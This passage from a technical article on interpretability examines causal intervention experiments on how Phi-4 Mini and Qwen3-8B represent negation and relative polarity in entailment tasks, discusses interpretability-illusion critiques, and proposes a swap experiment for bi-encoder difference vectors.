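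| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3% | 41.7% | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0% | 52.4% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Relative polarity | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Match | 88.4% | 68.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |

The separate polarities are easiest to find at the end of the claim, and relative polarity persists to the answer. This is consistent with the model comparing the polarities and then keeping only the result. Doan and colleagues also filled each subspace with values from randomly chosen prompts, and did the same with random subspaces of equal size. Disrupting the subspace for relative polarity lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 points more than disrupting a random one. They had found this subspace using only "did not", but swaps from "did not" to "never", "failed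 to" and other forms of negation were still at least 98.3% accurate.

### Relation or decision?

The results for relative polarity come from prompts in which the events match, where a relative polarity of 1 always means "true" and −1 always means "false". A subspace that holds only the model's decision between "true" and "false" would pass every control, so these tests cannot distinguish it from one that holds the relation.

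When the events do not match, the relative polarity is still 1 or −1, but the answer is "cannot be determined" in both cases. Doan and colleagues therefore inserted values from non-matching sources into matching bases. If the subspace encoded relative polarity in every context, a source with the same relative polarity as the base would leave the answer unchanged. But the answer stayed the same in only 0.1% to 13.5% of these cases. A source with the opposite relative polarity reversed the answer in at least 99.6% of cases.

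The data used to find the subspace may explain this result. Whenever the base matched and the source did not, the source had the opposite relative polarity, so any subspace that reversed the answer in this situation scored well in the search. Such a subspace need not encode the relation. For example, a model might answer "true" when 2s − r is positive, where s is the value in the subspace and r the value elsewhere, and both are 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. If a non-matching source has s = 0, inserting it changes 2 − 1 = 1 to 0 − 1 = −1 for a true claim, and −2 + 1 = −1 to 0 + 1 = 1 for a false one, so the answer reverses in both cases. Doan and colleagues note that the search did not include the same-polarity case, and they do not rule out that another subspace would transfer properly.

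They also tested whether the two variables work together. They took a base whose events did not match and inserted a match from one source and a relative polarity from another, non-matching source. When the predicted answer was "false", Qwen gave it in 92.3% of cases and Phi in 62.8%. When it was "true", Qwen gave it in 98.5% and Phi in 92.3%. Inserting only one of the variables produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

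The model evidently combines information from the two subspaces. But inserting only the match should produce the answer that fits the base's own relative polarity. This rarely gave the predicted answer, so the predicted answer must usually have been the opposite one. The second insertion then had to reverse the answer, which non-matching sources tend to do anyway. Doan and colleagues therefore do not claim that the relative polarity keeps its meaning when it moves between contexts.

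Finally, they tested the subspaces on 620 MultiNLI pairs, in groups of four that combined an affirmative or negated premise with an affirmative or negated hypothesis. At the answer position, inserting the opposite relative polarity reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 84.6% of cases for Phi and 91.4% for Qwen. At the end of the claim, it did so in only 62.0% and 41.4% of cases. The subspaces therefore transfer well to natural text at the answer position, where the model has more or less decided, but poorly at the end of the claim, where one would look for the comparison itself.

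### Can the search find something that is not there?

Another problem is that searching for a subspace may find directions that change the output for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) called this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction, but the rest of the network does not use it. The second affects the output, but is 0 for every real input. The vectors for entailment and contradiction are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

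The direction B = (0.71, 0.71) mixes the two entries. The contradiction's vector minus the entailment's is (−2, 0). The part of this difference along B is (−1, −1), and adding it to the entailment's vector gives (0, −1). This changes the second entry, and therefore the output. In normal use, however, the second entry never varies and the first never affects the output, so the swap only appears to show that the network reads the relation from B.

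*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The first objection has some merit, since many directions have no effect on the next layer of a network, and a useful subspace will often include some of them. But it does not make the example above harmless. One can check for such cases by swapping only the part of the subspace that the next layer responds to. In the example, this part is the second entry, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. If the effect remains, the subspace carries at least some of the relation in a form that the network normally uses.

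*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. Distributed alignment search rotates the vectors before it swaps part of them. A rotation is linear, but the theory behind the method doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible function can replace the rotation, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Using nonlinear functions, they reached 100% intervention accuracy on language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

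This means that the conclusions of studies that use rotations, including Doan and colleagues', depend on the assumption that models encode variables linearly, though it does not refute them. Even linear searches need checking. Geiger and colleagues ran theirs on untrained networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. The search found nothing to exploit in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a stricter control than using a random subspace, because the random subspace is not optimised.

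An intervention can also change its target only partly, or change other properties too. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) measures the first problem as completeness and the second as selectivity. Its own method needs no probe and moves a hidden vector in the direction that most favours the desired output. This makes the method effective for steering, but because the direction is chosen for its effect on the output, it cannot show that the classifier normally uses the relation to produce that output.

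### A design for the difference vector

The same kind of test suits the difference vector of a bi-encoder, and it can be simpler because the head receives this vector as a separate block. The design below moves the whole |u−v| vector from one pair into another and leaves u, v and u∗v unchanged. It does not search for a subspace, so illusory directions and overly flexible functions cannot produce the result.

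Swaps among the four pairs about the shop can distinguish contradiction from antonymy or negation, which a single swap from a contradictory pair into an entailed one would not do. The base pair is "The shop is shut" and "The shop is closed", which is an entailment with no antonym or negation. The last three columns give the label to expect after the swap, depending on what the block encodes.

| Source of the difference vector | Source's label | If it encodes contradiction | If it encodes antonyms | If it encodes negation |
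|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is open. The shop is closed. | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| The shop is open. The shop is not closed. | entailment | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
| The shop is shut. The shop is not closed. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| The door is shut. The door is closed. | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |

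Replacing |u−v| can make it inconsistent with the other blocks, and this inconsistency could change the label by itself. The last source controls for this. It has the same relation as the base, so using its |u−v| creates the same kind of inconsistency but should leave the label unchanged. For a fair comparison, its |u−v| should be about as far from the base's as the contradictory source's is.

A full experiment would use several hundred such sets, with words and sentence patterns absent from the classifier's training data. It should report the lowest success rate among the sources, as Doan and colleagues do, instead of the average. If the classifier predicts contradiction in 95% of cases with the first source but in 30% with the second, the block mostly encodes antonyms. The experiment should also include the reverse swaps, from entailed pairs into contradictory ones, and repeat everything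 with u∗v alone and with both blocks together.

Label copying is harder to rule out because contradiction is one of the labels. A block that encodes the relation and one that only encodes the source's label lead to the same prediction. Telling them apart requires a finer relation whose effect on the label depends on the context. Antonymy is suitable if there is a middle ground between the two words. "The house is big" contradicts "The house is small", but "The house is not big" is neutral towards "The house is not small", since the house could be medium-sized.

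One test uses the contradictory pair without "not" as the source and the entailment pair "The house is not big" and "The house is not large" as the base. If |u−v| encodes antonymy and the head detects the "not" from u and v, the label should change to neutral. If |u−v| encodes only the source's label, the label should change to contradiction.

With a single-layer head, one can calculate the outcome of every swap in advance. Let c be the block's weights for contradiction minus its weights for entailment. Swapping the block changes the contradiction score, relative to the entailment score, by

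c·(|u−v|_source − |u−v|_base)

This amount does not depend on the other blocks, so it doesn't matter that they are inconsistent with the new difference vector. One only needs to compute the contribution c·|u−v| for each of the four pairs about the shop. Suppose the contributions are 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.5, in the original order. Moving the block from the first pair into the third raises the contradiction score by 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8, which may well change the label. But the relation effect is only (2.1 + 0.5 − 1.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2, while the antonym effect is (2.1 + 1.9 − 0.3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.6.

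The u and v blocks of such a head score each text separately, so they cannot contribute to the relation effect. The relation effect of the whole classifier is therefore the sum of the effects of |u−v| and u∗v. If the total is 2.0 and |u−v| accounts for 0.2, the classifier distinguishes contradiction from its two most obvious cues on these pairs, but almost entirely through u∗v.
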